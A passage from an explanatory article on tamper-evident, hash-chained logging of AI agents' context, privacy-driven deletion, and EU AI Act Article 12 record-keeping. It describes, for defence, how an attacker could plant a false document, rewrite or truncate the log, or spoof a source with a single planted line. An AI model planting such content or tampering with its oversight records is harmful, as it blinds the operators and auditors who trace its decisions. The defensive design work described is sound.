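Many current models also produce reasoning that the provider hides or returns only as a summary. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of reasoning tokens, but Wang notes that the conventions don't expose the reasoning itself. This is a limited loss for tracing, since a model's stated reasons are weak evidence of what influenced it. But hidden reasoning can still carry information into later calls, because some providers return it in encrypted form for the operator's software to send back with the next call. Although nobody outside the provider can read such a block, the runtime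 should log it as an item in the context, with everything that was in the model's context when it produced the block as its parents.

Once a provider withdraws the model that placed o1, the manufacturer can replay the saved context only on a different model. That would show whether D influences that model's choice, which is weak evidence about the original decision. An operator that learns of a retirement date could replay its agent's most important recent decisions beforehand, but only to test inputs it already suspects. An operator using an open-weight model can avoid the problem by keeping the weights and the software that ran them.

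### Protecting the log from changes

An attacker who planted D may also want to remove the evidence, and an agent that can edit files may overwrite its own log by accident. Shah and Kathrotia keep the log in a store that the agent can't modify. They also link the records with a *hash chain*, so that any later change is detectable. A hash function *H* turns any text into a short code, and even a tiny change to the text gives a different code. Each record *r*ᵢ gets the code

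*h*ᵢ = *H*(*r*ᵢ, *h*ᵢ₋₁),

which depends on the record and on the code before it. If someone changes the record for step 16, its code no longer matches the one that the software used to compute the code for step 17. To hide the change, the attacker has to recompute every later code as well.

An attacker with full control of the log can do that, or can cut off the most recent records and leave a shorter chain that looks valid. The operator can guard against both by regularly sending the latest code to someone else, such as an auditor. Shah and Kathrotia's Agent Flight Recorder can publish its codes on a public ledger. In tests on artificial data, it detected edited, deleted and reordered records. It added about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event.

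A hash chain shows only that a record hasn't changed since the software wrote it, and the record may have been wrong from the start. For example, a web page could include the line "source: approved supplier database", and poorly written software might log that as the page's origin. In a study that Shah and Kathrotia cite, a single planted line defeated a simple check of this kind in most of the runs that the check would otherwise have flagged. The runtime can prevent this by recording each item's source from the tool call that fetched it and ignoring any source named in the text.

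Few agent systems yet keep logs that reveal tampering. In their survey of agent tracing, Wang, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 71 works and found few that reported such logs.

### Privacy and the duty to delete

A complete log contains everything the agent has read, including personal messages, customers' addresses and staff records. But the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data no longer than they need it, and it gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances. A log that only grows, like those in *L3M* and *Springdrift*, needs some way to meet erasure requests.

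Shah and Kathrotia keep the texts in an encrypted or access-controlled store, separate from the hash-chained records that refer to them. Those records contain mostly identifiers and codes. The operator can then erase a text without breaking the chain. An ordinary hash doesn't hide a short value well, because anyone can hash every name on a staff list and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia therefore suggest *keyed hashes*, which nobody can compute without a secret key. A keyed hash may still count as personal data while the company has the key, so keyed hashing reduces the risk without removing the legal duty.

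After an operator erases a text, an investigator can still follow the log's links from that text to its descendants, but can no longer replay the decisions that used it or check what it supported. An operator that expects to delete texts early should first test the influence of suspicious ones.

The parent links also help a company comply with a request for erasure. A customer may ask the manufacturer to delete an email that the agent has already summarised in three memories. *Always-On Agents* lists the survival of deleted information in derived records among the problems that current agents do nothing to prevent. The forward search used to find records derived from a false document can also find those three memories.

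How long each record is kept can depend on what it is used for. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the parts of a session that fed into a memory for as long as the memory exists. Otherwise, an agent could still be acting on "prefer A" a year later with no record of where the preference came from. If a company can't keep the text that long, it can at least keep the links, which take little space. Full contexts are mainly useful for replay, so there is less reason to keep them once the model is no longer available.

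### What the EU AI Act requires

Some companies will soon have a legal duty to keep logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* page says high-risk AI systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, with a level of traceability that suits their purpose. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, a law firm's copy of the text, the logs must help with identifying risks and substantial changes to the system, monitoring it after it goes on the market, and monitoring its operation. Companies that use a high-risk system must keep its logs for at least six months under Article 26(6), according to the summary in BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*.

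These duties don't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them. According to AKOS, a Slovenian regulator, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The National Law Review says these include AI used in employment, education and credit assessment. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

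Article 12 describes what the logs are for and mostly lets the developer choose which fields to record. A hiring agent could log every input, output and tool call and still not show which memories a false reference had affected. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs also record too little for the Act's own purposes when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight. On that view, if a recruiter approved the agent's shortlist, the log should show what the recruiter saw and was responsible for checking. That information would also help with recovery, since the recruiter may have to reconsider the decision.

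An agent that only buys machine parts would probably not count as high-risk, so Article 12 wouldn't require the manufacturer to keep any of these records. Even for companies that must keep logs, the legal minimum of six months may be too short. If a company deletes its logs after six months and learns in September that a document from January was false, it will no longer have a record of the step in which the agent read it.
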